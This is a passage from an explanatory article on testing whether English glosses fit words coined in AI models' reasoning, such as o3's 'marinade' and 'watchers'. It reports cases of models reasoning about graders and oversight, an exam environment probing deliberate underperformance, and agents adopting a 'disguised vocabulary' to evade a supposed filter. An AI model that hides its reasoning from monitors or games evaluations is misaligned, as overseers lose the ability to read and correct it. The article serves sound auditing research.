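# Testing whether an English gloss fits a word coined by an AI model

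## Coined words, and why a plausible gloss needs testing

A coined word is a string that a language model invents, or an ordinary word that it uses in a sense standard English lacks. Researchers usually propose a gloss for it, an English word or phrase that they think means the same. They find the gloss by reading contexts, which are passages that contain the word and enough surrounding text to test a reading. The gloss may be right, or it may only be a good guess at what an English speaker would have meant by the word. Researchers need an experiment to tell which.

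Many coined words come from the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. Developers and outside auditors read this text to find out whether a model is cheating on a task or misleading its user, so a wrong gloss can seriously mislead them. Suppose a model writes that "watchers" might check its work. If the word means whatever grades or monitors the output from outside the task, the model is reasoning about oversight, and an auditor will want to know what it does next. But programmers also use "watcher" for a process that reruns tests whenever a file changes, and if the model means that, it is describing routine engineering.

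### Where coined words turn up

The best-known example is "marinade", which OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 have both written in their chains of thought on tasks unrelated to food. In reasoning about a piece of code, it followed the verb "ensure", where English would name a requirement. On an organic chemistry question, o3 wrote "Let's marinade" as a full sentence, among repetitions of "vantage", "illusions", "parted" and "overshadow". The word is a noun in the first case and a verb in the second, so a single gloss would have to account for both uses.

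Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model introduced in June 2026. It describes the thinking text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, usually because of jargon or a telegraphic style. In rare cases, a passage is almost completely illegible. Older Claude models summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts, and researchers reviewed the summaries. In a few training environments with long runs, the model drifted into invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis, then typically returned to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or answered a person.

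The model's writing was worst on a card puzzle, where it would begin in plain language and gradually become incomprehensible. In the passage Anthropic prints, the model mentions cards it has "celled" and a "rotator". Anyone who knows patience games will take "celled" to mean that a card sits in a temporary holding slot. "Rotator" could mean the one slot that cards pass through in turn, or the card passing through it. Anthropic doesn't explain either word.

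Agents, which are programs built on language models that act on their own over many steps, also coin words when they talk to each other. Emergence, a company in New York, runs simulated towns for such agents. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe the platform in *Emergence World*. They built it because most evaluations last minutes or hours and miss behaviour that takes weeks to develop. A second run made the news in September 2026. It had eight worlds that started with ten agents each, according to *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения* in The Insider, whose journalists read the company's full report. Seven worlds ran on a single developer's models and the eighth on a mixture, and most ran for sixteen days.

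These agents invented expressions without being told to. Agents running on a DeepSeek model called an agent that makes tools for others a "forge-smith". Agents running on a Google model wrote of kintsugi, the Japanese craft of mending broken pots with visible seams, and the researchers took the word to mean the system's resilience. A Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The accepted gloss for "cold hands" is "independent reviewers".

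Reports differ in how confidently they state that gloss. Robert Booth wrote the story for the Guardian, and ИноСМИ's *Эксперты бьют тревогу* (2026) carries it in Russian translation. Booth states the meaning of "cold hands" without hedging, but says that the "paper" apparently referred to a document and that the sentence seemed to mean research grew more accurate by passing three independent reviewers. The Czech news site iDNES.cz attributes the whole reading to the researchers and drops the hedges. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reports as fact that agents began calling independent reviewers "cold hands".

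None of these accounts mentions a test of the gloss, and neither does The Insider. Emergence did measure legibility, by having language models judge whether a technically trained observer could recover the general sense of a message. By that standard, 40% of the messages in the Gemini world failed, 35% in the OpenAI world and 30% in the Claude world. These scores can't show whether a reader who thinks they understand a message has understood it correctly. Outsiders could not check the glosses for themselves either, because Emergence had announced the full transcripts but not yet released them in late September, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

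SmarterArticles nevertheless gives a reason to trust the gloss. In the mixed world, "cold read" appeared 1,472 times, meaning a check by someone with no stake in the outcome. A reader who knows this can turn the sentence about cold hands into something a journal editor might say. On this view, the agents' language is compressed English, and a patient reader can recover the parts.

In English, a "cold read" is an actor's reading of a script she has never seen before. So "cold hands" might mean reviewers who are new to the document, or it might mean reviewers with no stake in it. Both glosses fit the published sentence, but they imply different choices about a reviewer who has no stake and has already read two drafts. An agent looking for cold hands would send her the third draft if the phrase means "independent", and would look for someone else if it means "new to the text". Finding out which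 gloss is right requires finding a case like this and seeing what the agent does.

### Why asking the model is not enough

A model asked what it meant by a coined word can give different answers when asked again. One user showed GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, a snippet containing "marinade", told it that the word came from its own chain of thought and that it used the word often, and asked for the meaning. GPT-5 replied that "marinade" was its shorthand for a must-have constraint, something to bake into the solution, and that in the snippet it meant the code had to call a particular version of GPT-3.5. It added that it sometimes used the word for soaking a model in context when setting up a prompt. When the user ran similar queries several more times, some answers stayed near the first one ("must keep"), some offered "let this soak in", and others were unrelated to either.

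The question had supplied most of the first answer. It presented the word as GPT-5's own and implied that it had a meaning, and the snippet used the word where any competent reader of English would expect a requirement. Because this was a new conversation, GPT-5 could see the quotation but not the reasoning that produced it, so its definition was only another reader's gloss. Models have given usable glosses of words that researchers deliberately trained into them, but those researchers knew the word's intended effect. A less leading method would be to stop the text after "we also must ensure marinade, meaning" and let the model continue. This avoids the question, but the result is still only a proposed gloss.

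A researcher gave o3 a string of words, "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim", and told it to keep thinking until it had worked out the meaning. The eight words are typical of o3's own reasoning, but o3 gave no definition and treated the string as a puzzle. It counted the letters in each word and turned the counts into letters, tried the initials, tried the initials of synonyms, and shifted letters along the alphabet. Then it began repeating the words themselves. It wrote the same string fourteen times before it broke off, and later fell into several more loops of about ten copies each. It never remarked that it was writing what it was trying to decode.

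The words may still be useful to o3 in its reasoning, even if it cannot explain them when they appear in its input. Training that rewards right answers can make a word useful in the chain of thought without teaching the model to explain it. Similarly, people use "even" and "the" correctly but would struggle to define them.

The researcher replied that o3 had produced the strange words and analysed them in the same chain of thought without connecting the two, so the gap between input and reasoning cannot be the whole explanation. This is a fair point about how poorly o3 recognises its own vocabulary, but it does not settle whether writing "marinade" changes what o3 does next. A model could be influenced by a word it fails to recognise as its own.

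### Four hypotheses

For any coined word with a proposed gloss, a test has to separate four hypotheses:

- The word has the proposed meaning.
- It has another meaning, which happens to make sense in the passages that researchers have read.
- It has several meanings, and the gloss captures at most one of them.
- It has no meaning, and is padding or a leftover of training.

Some evidence suggests that opaque language can carry meaning. *GlossoGen* (2026), a controlled study, had agents send each other messages under different time budgets. The researchers measured each message's perplexity, which is high when the text is hard for a model trained on English to predict. Agents with no need to depart from English stayed close to it. Under a tight budget, in runs that included postmortem stages, agents went well beyond abbreviation and used a systematic language that, the researchers argue, most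 people would struggle to decode. Some of these runs succeeded at their task, which would be odd if the messages were noise. But high perplexity alone doesn't show that a message has meaning, because gibberish scores high too.

A gloss can also be wrong because the model chose its words to mislead. Anthropic's system card describes several Mythos 5 agents that shared a workspace by accident and killed each other's processes. Some blamed a nonexistent keyword filter and decided to use what they called a "disguised vocabulary". An observer who read those words in their usual sense would have misunderstood them. This seems to be rare, and The Insider notes that Emergence's researchers do not regard shared jargon alone as a sign of concealment.

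GPT-5's explanations of "marinade" illustrate how a coined word might have several meanings. One describes a requirement, and another describes a way of preparing a prompt. If the word really had both meanings, a gloss for the requirement would do well on coding tasks but fail elsewhere, and an average over all passages would hide the failure.

The loops in o3's reasoning are the obvious candidates for words without meaning, because it is hard to see what a model could calculate by writing the same string of words fourteen times. OpenAI has allowed the release of a few o3 chains of thought from before the model's safety training. In these, the repetitive strings are much rarer, but single odd words such as "Myself" and "Redwood" are already common. This suggests that the loops are a by-product of late training, although the sample is small. It also suggests that conclusions about the loops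 may not hold for every strange word in the same transcript.

A phrase may also gradually lose its meaning. Mistral agents wrote "the ledger remembers" about five thousand times in the Emergence run, at first as a warning that past actions would count when others judged an agent. By the end, according to SmarterArticles, agents were using it more as a stamp than as a sentence. A gloss that is accurate for the early uses could therefore explain nothing about the late ones.

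A strange word may come from the way a model is served rather than from the model itself. Users of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 disagree over whether its illegible passages come from the model or from badly configured servers, which can make it produce strings of unrelated words. A team that finds a strange word would do well to reproduce it on a second set-up before trying to interpret it.

### Why a good fit proves little

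A gloss that reads well in the passages it was based on has passed only a very weak test, because the researchers chose it for reading well there. Several different glosses can also fit the same passage. After "ensure", a reader will accept "the requirement", "the right format" or "consistency", and the surrounding text often makes the point clear without the coined word.

A researcher who tries enough wrong glosses can easily find one that fits every passage by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong gloss has a 70% chance of reading acceptably in any one passage, and that passages and glosses are independent. A given wrong gloss then fits all five passages in a sample with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the researcher tries ten wrong glosses on those passages, the probability that at least one fits all five is 1 − (1 − 0.7⁵)¹⁰, or about 84%. On twenty new passages, that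 gloss would fit all of them with probability 0.7²⁰, which is less than one in a thousand.

Even on new passages, a gloss has to be tested by whether the model writes and does the same things after it as after the coined word. Checking only whether the sentence still makes sense to a reader is not sufficient, because almost any gloss would make sense in place of a word that is meaningless padding.

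In an example with invented numbers, a team has 600 transcripts that each contain "watchers" once, 100 from each of six task environments. The team sets some of these contexts aside and uses the rest to arrive at the gloss "whatever grades or monitors my output from outside the task". In each held-out context, it then replaces "watchers" with the gloss, lets the model continue from there, and compares the result with what the model does after the original word. It also tries deleting the word, because if the deletion changes nothing, there is no effect for the gloss to reproduce. Separately, it uses the gloss to predict what the unaltered model does in held-out contexts, and writes the predictions down before looking. It accepts the word and gloss as equivalent only if the difference in behaviour stays within a margin it fixed in advance. If the gloss holds in some environments and fails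 in others, the team asks whether "watchers" has more than one sense, and tests any new glosses on contexts it has not yet used.

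## Setting contexts aside and writing a gloss that can fail

Before a team can test a gloss, someone has to notice the word. The easiest way is to have a program divide each word's frequency in a model's chains of thought by its frequency in general web text, then list the words with the most extreme ratios. Words such as o3's "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" stand out immediately.

Counting words does not pick out ordinary words used in a new sense. OpenAI's study *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, followed o3 through a stretch of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The study uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside a task's scenario. As training went on, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator"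 to refer to such scoring or oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya knew the counting method, but they needed extensive manual review to spot these three words.

For example, suppose a model's chains of thought run to 120 million words and contain "watchers" 600 times, or 5 times per million. If web text has the word 4 times per million, the ratio of the two rates is 1.25, and thousands of unremarkable words will rank above it. A word that occurs 500 times per million in the chains of thought and once per million on the web has a ratio of 500 and will rank at the top.

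An early checkpoint, a copy of the same model saved earlier in training, may be a better baseline than the web. According to OpenAI's counts, o3 rarely used "watchers" and the other terms at the start of this training and used them more as it continued. If a word becomes ten times as common between two checkpoints on the same tasks, it is worth checking, even if it is a familiar English word. But this comparison only finds candidates, and a person still has to read the passages and decide whether the model uses the word oddly.

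### Collecting every occurrence

The team should then collect every occurrence of the word, selecting by spelling and not by meaning. If it kept only the passages where "watchers" seems to refer to oversight and discarded the rest as ordinary English, a gloss about oversight would fit everything that remained. OpenAI instead reported how often each term referred to something outside the story at each checkpoint, which also accounts for the other uses.

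Some uses of the word are ordinary. If a coding task includes a file that mentions a "watcher" process, a model that repeats the term hasn't coined it. The team can exclude such cases if it uses a rule that doesn't depend on the gloss, such as dropping every transcript whose prompt or files already contain the word.

It is safer to count different forms of a word separately at first and pool them later if the model uses them the same way. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and two forms of the same word may have no token in common. In o3, "overshadow" and "overshadows" share no token, so the model could use one form strangely and the other normally. The team also needs the raw chain of thought, because the summaries that developers show to users can leave out the strange words.

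Any passage that someone read while finding the word belongs with the derivation contexts, since it helped to suggest the meaning.

### What to keep together when splitting

The unit that a split keeps whole limits how demanding the test can be. Assigning single sentences at random gives a much weaker test than assigning whole environments.

| Unit that stays on one side of the split | Question the held-out contexts can answer |
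|---|---|
| Sentence | Does the gloss fit other sentences in transcripts its author has already read? |
| Transcript | Does it fit new attempts at the same tasks? |
| Environment | Does it fit tasks its author has never seen? |
| Checkpoint | Does it fit the same model earlier or later in training? |
| Training run | Does it fit a sister model that went through the same training separately? |

Splitting by sentence is rarely worth doing. Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) found in *One Sense Per Discourse* that when an ambiguous English word such as "sentence" appears more than once in a well-written text, the uses are extremely likely to share a sense. The pattern may be weaker in chains of thought, which are often not well written. Still, someone who has worked out what "watchers" means in the third paragraph of a transcript has probably also worked out what it means in the ninth, so the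 ninth adds little as a test. Transcripts that start from the same prompt have a milder version of this problem, so the team should keep them together too.

Another of o3's words, "Redwood", illustrates why it helps to split transcripts by environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes realised it was in an evaluation but wrongly attributed it to Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI then looked at "Redwood" in o3's reasoning across five test environments and found that how often the word appeared and how it was used varied between them. The word usually related to deception, evaluation or alignment, but it did not always name an organisation. A researcher who had read only transcripts where "Redwood" named the evaluator would gloss it as "Redwood Research", and more transcripts from that environment would probably confirm the gloss, while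 transcripts from a different one could expose the mistake. OpenAI pooled the same five environments when it counted uses of "watchers", so its figures can't show whether that word means the same thing in each.

Splitting the contexts by checkpoint tests whether a word's meaning changed during training. OpenAI found that some terms did change meaning, and that "watchers" came to refer more often to something outside the story. A gloss based on the last checkpoint could therefore fail on an early one and still be right about the finished model.

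Separate training runs may differ even more. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on school mathematics problems. One method rewarded only correct final answers, which put no direct pressure on the wording of the reasoning. The other trained the models to imitate worked solutions. They ran each method five times per model with different random seeds, then cut the reasoning short at ten points and had the sister runs predict the answer it was leading to, without seeing the problem.

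Llama and Gemma runs that had trained on rewards understood each other less well than runs that had imitated solutions. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each rewarded run had drifted in its own direction. The result was reversed for Qwen, but Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering. Only other runs read the reasoning, so part of the gap may exist because the rewarded runs' reasoning is harder for anyone to follow. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the test measured whole chains of reasoning, not single words. The result is still a good reason not to assume that "marinade" means the same in GPT-5 as in o3 just because both models write it.

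The right unit for the split depends on what the team wants to claim. An auditor usually has one finished model and wants to read its reasoning on tasks that nobody has examined yet, which calls for a split by environment. In the invented example, the six environments are an exam, a survey, a coding job, a log-keeping job, a bargaining game and a web research task. Before reading any transcripts, the team picks the exam and the survey, which provide 200 derivation contexts, and holds out the other four environments, which provide 400. With a random split of the same size, the gloss's author would have seen about 33 transcripts from every environment. The number of contexts needed depends on the equivalence margin.

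### When one phrase fills the sample

Even a careful split of the contexts can test a phrase instead of a word. In one published set of o3 transcripts, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" end the exact string "—they parted disclaim marinade", and all 100 come from an environment that tests whether the model will deliberately do badly on an exam.

If a team split these occurrences in half at random, it would expect about 50 copies of the phrase in each half, so the phrase would make up most of both the contexts the gloss's author sees and the held-out contexts. A gloss that fit the phrase and failed everywhere else would be right in 100 of 114 cases, or about 88%. This is leakage, because the author has seen near-duplicates of the held-out contexts in the derivation contexts.

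In *One Sense Per Collocation*, Yarowsky found that an ambiguous English word keeps a single sense within a given collocation (a particular combination with neighbouring words) with 90–99% accuracy, depending on how he defined sense and collocation. If coined words behave similarly, 100 copies of one string are little more than one piece of evidence about what "marinade" means.

Splitting by environment would have kept all 100 copies on one side, but if that were the held-out side, the score would still depend almost entirely on a single phrase. The team should also compare the few words on either side of each occurrence, group the matches, and count each group once. For "marinade" this leaves at most 15 different contexts, which reflects much better how much anyone can learn from that set.

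Glossing "marinade" separately in that string may also be a mistake. Some English words, such as "beck" in "at beck and call", survive only inside a fixed expression. In *Theory and Practice of Lexicographic Definition*, Mel'čuk and Polguère (2018) give such words no definition of their own and refer the reader to the whole idiom. A team could likewise propose one gloss for the entire string and study the word in its other 14 occurrences.

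Leakage can also happen through people and tools. If a language model helps write the gloss, it should have access only to the derivation contexts. A researcher who has already read well-known examples of the word online should list them so the team can remove them from the held-out contexts.

### Writing a gloss that can replace the word

Dictionary makers have long held that a definition should be able to replace the word it defines, and this rule also suits testing a gloss. Mel'čuk (2013), in *Explanatory Combinatorial Dictionary*, gives a strict version in which the exchange must work in both directions and in any context, except where a text talks about the word itself, as in "'watchers' has eight letters". The result may be clumsy, but it must keep the sentence's meaning, not just its truth. In an exam environment, "the scoring script" might refer to the same thing as "watchers", so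 swapping them would keep a sentence true. That wouldn't make it a good gloss, because "watchers" could still apply to something else in the survey.

The rule separates two ways a gloss can be wrong. A gloss that adds something to the word's meaning will fail in some contexts where the word occurs. For example, "the hidden tests that grade my code" would fail for "watchers" wherever there is no code. The other error is to leave out something essential, so that the gloss also fits other words. "Anyone who might see this" would fit "watchers", but also "readers" or "the user". A test that only replaces the word with the gloss may miss this second error, because a vague phrase fits almost anywhere.

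Even familiar near-synonyms can be hard to tell apart. Mel’čuk points out that "escaped" and "fled" are interchangeable in "Dith Pran escaped Cambodia", but that someone can "barely escape" a country and cannot "barely flee" it. To escape is to succeed at something, and a person can barely succeed. The two verbs would look equivalent in a hundred sentences without a word like "barely". A team with two plausible glosses therefore needs to think about which kinds of context would separate them, and make sure its rules for collecting contexts don't exclude those.

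Grammar matters too. Mel’čuk and Polguère require the core of a definition to be the same part of speech as the word. Matching the part of speech may not be enough. Mel’čuk cites a dictionary that defines "graft", in the sense of corruption, as a "practice" of obtaining money dishonestly. Both are nouns, but English allows "these various practices" and not "these various grafts". He prefers a definition that begins with "obtaining money", because "obtaining" behaves more like "graft" in a sentence.

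A coined word can be used as more than one part of speech. In o3's transcripts, "overshadows" is sometimes a verb meaning roughly "overrides", as when the model writes that something "overshadows user instruction" because a developer's instructions rank higher. Elsewhere it writes "They may test overshadow", where the word seems to be a noun. The gloss "overrides" fits the first case but doesn't make sense in the second. The team should write a gloss for each part of speech or state that its gloss covers only the verb.

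The gloss for "watchers" has a smaller problem of this kind. "Whatever grades or monitors my output from outside the task" is singular and can't follow "the". It fits into "watchers might check this" without other changes, but in "the watchers are strict" the team has to drop "the" and change "are" to "is". The team writes down these repairs before the test, because if it improvised them, it could smooth over the sentences where it hoped the gloss would succeed and leave the others awkward.

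A gloss also needs to be clear enough that a test could show it is wrong. Mel’čuk counts the senses that a French dictionary lists for the main words in its own definition of "hauteur" (height). Four of those words have 6, 3, 11 and 3 senses, so the definition formally has 594 readings. A human reader easily picks the intended one, but a researcher who wants a gloss to succeed may pick a different reading each time. The team therefore adds a note saying that "outside the task" covers a hidden scoring script and a developer who reads the logs later, but not a manager who appears in the story or the user who asked for the work.

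The gloss should leave out the team's predictions about what the model will do. Mel’čuk and Polguère, for example, define "French fries" as long thin pieces of potato fried in oil, and omit where the dish was invented and whether it is healthy. Similarly, the model may break fewer rules after writing "watchers", but that is a prediction to test. Adding it to the gloss would give the model an instruction that the original word may not have contained.

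### Words that no definition can replace

Lexicographers disagree about how far the rule can be applied. Mel’čuk argues that the idea of a definition collapses without it. Stock, in *The structure and function of definitions*, accepts that the rule gives dictionary makers a way to check their accuracy, but calls it "more hypothetical than real". In her view, the classic style of definition suits only concrete nouns well, and fits adjectives and function words badly. The rule can fail in practice even for a concrete noun. The *Collins English Dictionary* defines the mango fruit by its shape, rind, juice and colour, and refers back to "this tree", which has its own botanical definition. Stock doubts that anyone could easily understand a text with all that in place of "mango".

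Mel'čuk and Polguère agree that some words have no ordinary definition, including "the", the "it" in "it rains", and "not", which is too basic to break down into simpler meanings. Other words have a special meaning when used with a particular word. "Black" means "without milk or cream" in "black coffee", but a dictionary should record this under "coffee", since it isn't a general meaning of "black".

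The strict rule is the more useful starting point for testing because it makes a bad gloss fail visibly. Stock's objections help a team recognise when a failure has another cause. A coined word could work like "however" or "well", marking a turn in the reasoning without naming anything. Every noun the team substituted would then fail, even though the word has a real function. It would be better to describe how the model uses the word ("it writes this before it abandons a plan") and test that description by prediction. Length is easier to deal with. The gloss for "watchers" has ten words, short enough to insert in a sentence, and the explanations stay in the separate note.

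### Listing rivals and freezing the gloss

A gloss can look good simply because nobody has compared it with anything else. So the team writes down the other meanings that the derivation contexts allow, in the same grammatical form where possible. For "watchers" it lists three:

- "the people in the story who supervise me"
- "programs that react when a file changes"
- "anyone who may read this, including the user"

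The team then looks for situations where the candidates predict different behaviour. Suppose a log-keeping task says that the supervisor has gone home and will never see the logs. If "watchers" means people in the story, a model that writes the word after learning this should be referring to someone else who is still there, or should conclude that nobody will check. If it means an outside grader, the supervisor's absence should make no difference. The coding job is a good place to test the second rival, because programs that watch files are common there. The team should welcome such cases among its held-out contexts, because they could show that its own gloss is wrong.

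Next, the team freezes the gloss by recording and dating everything it could later change to keep the gloss from failing. The record contains the exact wording, the grammatical repairs, the note on scope and the three rivals. It also lists the 400 held-out transcripts, the rules for excluding or grouping contexts, and the predictions. A colleague who took no part in writing the gloss keeps the held-out transcripts and releases them only when the record is complete. Depositing a copy of the record with someone outside the team, or in a public registry, lets others check that nothing changed afterwards.

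The team may still find that its gloss was wrong. For example, "watchers" may turn out to include the user in the bargaining game. The team can widen its definition, but the transcripts it used to write the new gloss then become derivation contexts. It needs to test the wider gloss on fresh transcripts, preferably from environments it hasn't opened. The published result should include the original gloss and its failure, because readers need to know about the first attempt to judge the second.

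## Putting the gloss in the word's place and comparing what follows

Once the team has frozen the gloss, it can open the 400 held-out transcripts and start the substitution test, which compares what the model does after the gloss with what it does after "watchers". The method comes from research on whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) put a mistake into one sentence of a chain of thought, had the model rewrite the rest, and checked whether its final answer changed. The substitution test makes a smaller edit, and the desired result is the opposite, because a good gloss should not change what the model does next.

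### The procedure

In the invented example, suppose a transcript from the coding job contains the sentence "watchers might check whether I skipped the slow test". The team treats it, and every other held-out context, in five steps:

1. It cuts the transcript just after "watchers" and discards the rest.
2. It makes several copies of what remains, leaves some as they are, and changes only the coined word in the others.
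3. It restores the task's files to their state at the cut, then has the model continue from each copy many times until the task ends.
4. It shuffles the continuations and gives them to scorers who don't know which copy each one came from.
5. It works out how often the model broke one of the task's rules after each version of the text, and compares the versions.

The team cuts the text right after the word because what follows may already contain the model's decision. If they left in "so I'd better run it", the model would probably run the test whatever replaced "watchers". Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models finished solutions to school maths problems, with correct steps but a wrong answer in the last line. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 99% of the problems correctly when the last line was right and none when it was wrong. The effect is weaker in larger models,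 and the 32-billion-parameter version fell only from 96% to 94%. In a paraphrasing test, Lanham and colleagues avoided the problem by rewording the start of the reasoning and letting the model write the end, where it nearly always states its answer.

Cutting there also makes some of the planned grammatical repairs unnecessary, because the model writes its own verb after the gloss.

A model continues the same text differently each time, so a single continuation per version is weak evidence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 continuations for each sentence they studied in *Thought Branches*. In the invented example, the team samples 20 per version in each of the 400 contexts, which makes 8,000 per version. With the same total, it could have sampled 100 per version in each of 80 contexts. That would measure each context more precisely, but the team wants to know what the word means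 across tasks, so more contexts are more useful.

The scorers see only the text after the cut. They may still be able to tell which version they are reading, since a model that has just written "watchers" may well write it again, so the team blanks out the coined word and every candidate gloss wherever they recur. A language model can do the scoring if the team checks it against a second judge. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, used GPT-5 to judge whether a model had gone back on an inserted opinion. Its verdicts agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.6's at a kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

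### Which occurrence, whose text and what to measure

In the running example, each transcript contains "watchers" only once. A word like "marinade" may occur thirty times in one chain of thought, so the team has to decide how many occurrences to replace. If it replaces only the last one, the model may treat "marinade" and "the requirement" as two different things. If it replaces all of them, the text is consistent, but the team can't tell which replacement made a difference, and a word with two senses will get the wrong gloss in some places. The simplest solution is to cut at the first occurrence, where there is nothing earlier to replace. The team can then replace every occurrence up to a later cut as a second, separate test.

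The team should make the edit in the model's own reasoning, where the word occurs. Putting the word in a prompt would test only how the model reads it, and o3 failed to recognise its own vocabulary in prompts.

The team also has to choose between sampling continuations and reading off the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token. Probabilities take little compute and have no sampling noise, but right after the word they mostly reflect grammar. A plural verb is likely after "watchers" and a singular one after "whatever grades or monitors my output from outside the task", so even a perfect gloss would look bad. Probabilities are more useful when the decision comes down to one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Lanham and colleagues measured answers this way, after the model had finished its reasoning. In a coding job, the decision to skip a test may come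 hundreds of words after "watchers", so the team has to sample those words to find out whether the model skips it.

### What access the test needs

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the whole test. They can prefill the chain of thought (start it with any text they choose), read the probabilities, and block the model from writing a given word.

Outsiders usually can't run this test on the models that coin the most interesting words. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) leaves out proprietary frontier models because their interfaces don't let users prefill the chain of thought. This rules out a proper outside test of "marinade" in o3 or GPT-5. Researchers who studied o3's transcripts did not find the same vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI open-weight model that would be the obvious substitute.

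A partial workaround exists for some closed models. Wang and colleagues switched off the model's real reasoning and began its visible reply with an opening thinking tag and some text, which the model then continued as if it were thinking. This works only if the provider lets users write the start of the reply. It also moves the word out of the hidden reasoning where training shaped it, so finding no effect could mean only that the model treats the two places differently. Pasting the transcript into an ordinary prompt and asking the model to continue it is a still weaker test. Otherwise, an outsider can ask the developer to run the test, or use forward prediction, which requires raw transcripts but no editing.

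### The comparison arms

The gloss and the original word could lead to the same behaviour for reasons unrelated to meaning, so comparing only those two isn't enough. Each further version of the text, or arm, tests one of these reasons. The running example has ten arms with 8,000 continuations each, for a total of 80,000.

| Arm | What stands in place of "watchers" | What the arm helps to rule out |
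|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | "watchers" | Nothing by itself; the other arms are compared with it |
| Unaltered text, sampled again | "watchers" | A difference is only sampling noise |
| Gloss | "whatever grades or monitors my output from outside the task" | This is the claim under test |
| Deletion control | Nothing | The word has no effect to reproduce |
| Random word | An unrelated noun, new in each context, such as "gardeners" | Any noun would do |
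| Random phrase | "whatever waters or prunes my roses from outside the fence" | Any long phrase of this shape would do |
| Ordinary meaning | "onlookers" | The model uses the word in its usual English sense |
| First rival | "the people in the story who supervise me" | The word refers to characters in the task |
| Second rival | "programs that react when a file changes" | The word is a programming term |
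| Third rival | "anyone who may read this, including the user" | The gloss is too narrow |

The second batch from the unaltered text shows how much two batches differ by chance. If the model breaks a rule half the time in some context, two batches of 20 continuations from identical text will differ by 12.5 percentage points on average, so a difference of that size in a single context is not evidence against the gloss. The team should also compare the environments one by one, because opposite effects in two of them could cancel out. The equivalence margin determines how small any remaining difference must be.

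The deletion control is hard to run when the transcript ends at the coined word, because deleting the word takes the model back to the moment before it wrote it, and it may write "watchers" again. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) used the same comparison in *Cliff Tokens* to study single tokens in maths solutions. In solutions that ended in a wrong answer, they sampled 64 continuations from each position and looked for tokens at which the success rate fell by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise. They then drew fresh samples from just before and just after the first such token. On one set of school problems, Llama-3.1-8B was right 60% of the time when it started before the token and 23% when it started after it. A single token can therefore have a large effect, but Ko and colleagues picked these tokens because they seemed harmful, and most words will matter much less.

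Even if the model doesn't repeat the deleted word immediately, it can return to the same idea later. Macar and colleagues found that models often restate an idea after researchers remove the sentence that contained it. They resampled until the idea stayed out, and measured the effect only in those continuations. A gloss team can at least count how often "watchers", or a plain English equivalent such as "graders", returns in the deletion arm. If it returns in most continuations, a small difference between deletion and the unaltered text doesn't mean the word has no effect. The team can also keep the rest of the clause, so that the text reads "might check whether I skipped the slow test", and end the text at that point in every arm. The word's place then stays empty, but the sentence is ungrammatical.

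The two random arms control for that damage. "Gardeners might check whether I skipped the slow test" is grammatical but odd, so it shows how the model behaves when the sentence loses its sense. The random phrase controls for length, since the gloss replaces one word with ten. If the model behaves the same after "gardeners" as after "watchers", its behavior probably doesn't depend on the word, so the same behavior after the gloss isn't evidence that the gloss fits.

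The ordinary meaning and the rival glosses are harder to rule out, because they all make some sense. If "onlookers" matches the original as well as the gloss does, there is little reason to think the model has coined anything. If a rival ties with the gloss in all four environments, the comparison can't decide between them.

### An informal experiment with o3

An online exchange about o3's vocabulary shows why these controls matter. One user asked o3 for a new kind of Sudoku with few rules, few given digits and a unique solution, and added two strings of o3's odd words to the request, "dislaim [sic] marinade disclaim illusions" and "—they disclaim vantage overshadow overshadow". In its visible reasoning, o3 started on the puzzle without mentioning either string. The user then replaced them with "glitch quantum glitch syntax" and "fx glitch neural buffer buffer". This time o3 remarked that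 the first new string seemed to be a stylistic choice that didn't affect the logic. The user reported that these random words also influenced the puzzle in obvious ways.

The user tentatively suggested that the odd words work like padding, nudging the model's internal state in some simple direction without having a meaning or following grammar. The user later doubted this, because the "marinade" phrase that o3 had written 100 times in identical form didn't look like pure padding.

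A second user tried to repeat the experiment and got a much weaker result. Given the prompt with "glitch" and "quantum", o3 commented only on using few digits "for a more glitchy feel". This user then replaced the odd words with near-synonyms, such as "renounce sauce renounce visions". o3 again commented only briefly, describing the request as mentioning "renouncing references". The request did not mention references, though o3 may have read "sauce" as internet slang for "source".

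Nobody reported running any prompt more than once, so the difference between the first user's two results could be random variation between runs. Neither user reported testing a prompt with the extra words deleted. The random words weren't neutral, since a glitch-themed Sudoku is easier to imagine than a disclaim-themed one. The second user's synonyms were better in this respect. Both users also changed several words at once and saw only a summary of o3's reasoning, which might have left out a remark about the odd words.

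Even a clear result would have shown only how o3 reads the words in a prompt. It may skip them there, as it has learned to skip stray text on web pages.

### Why removing text is weaker evidence than replacing it

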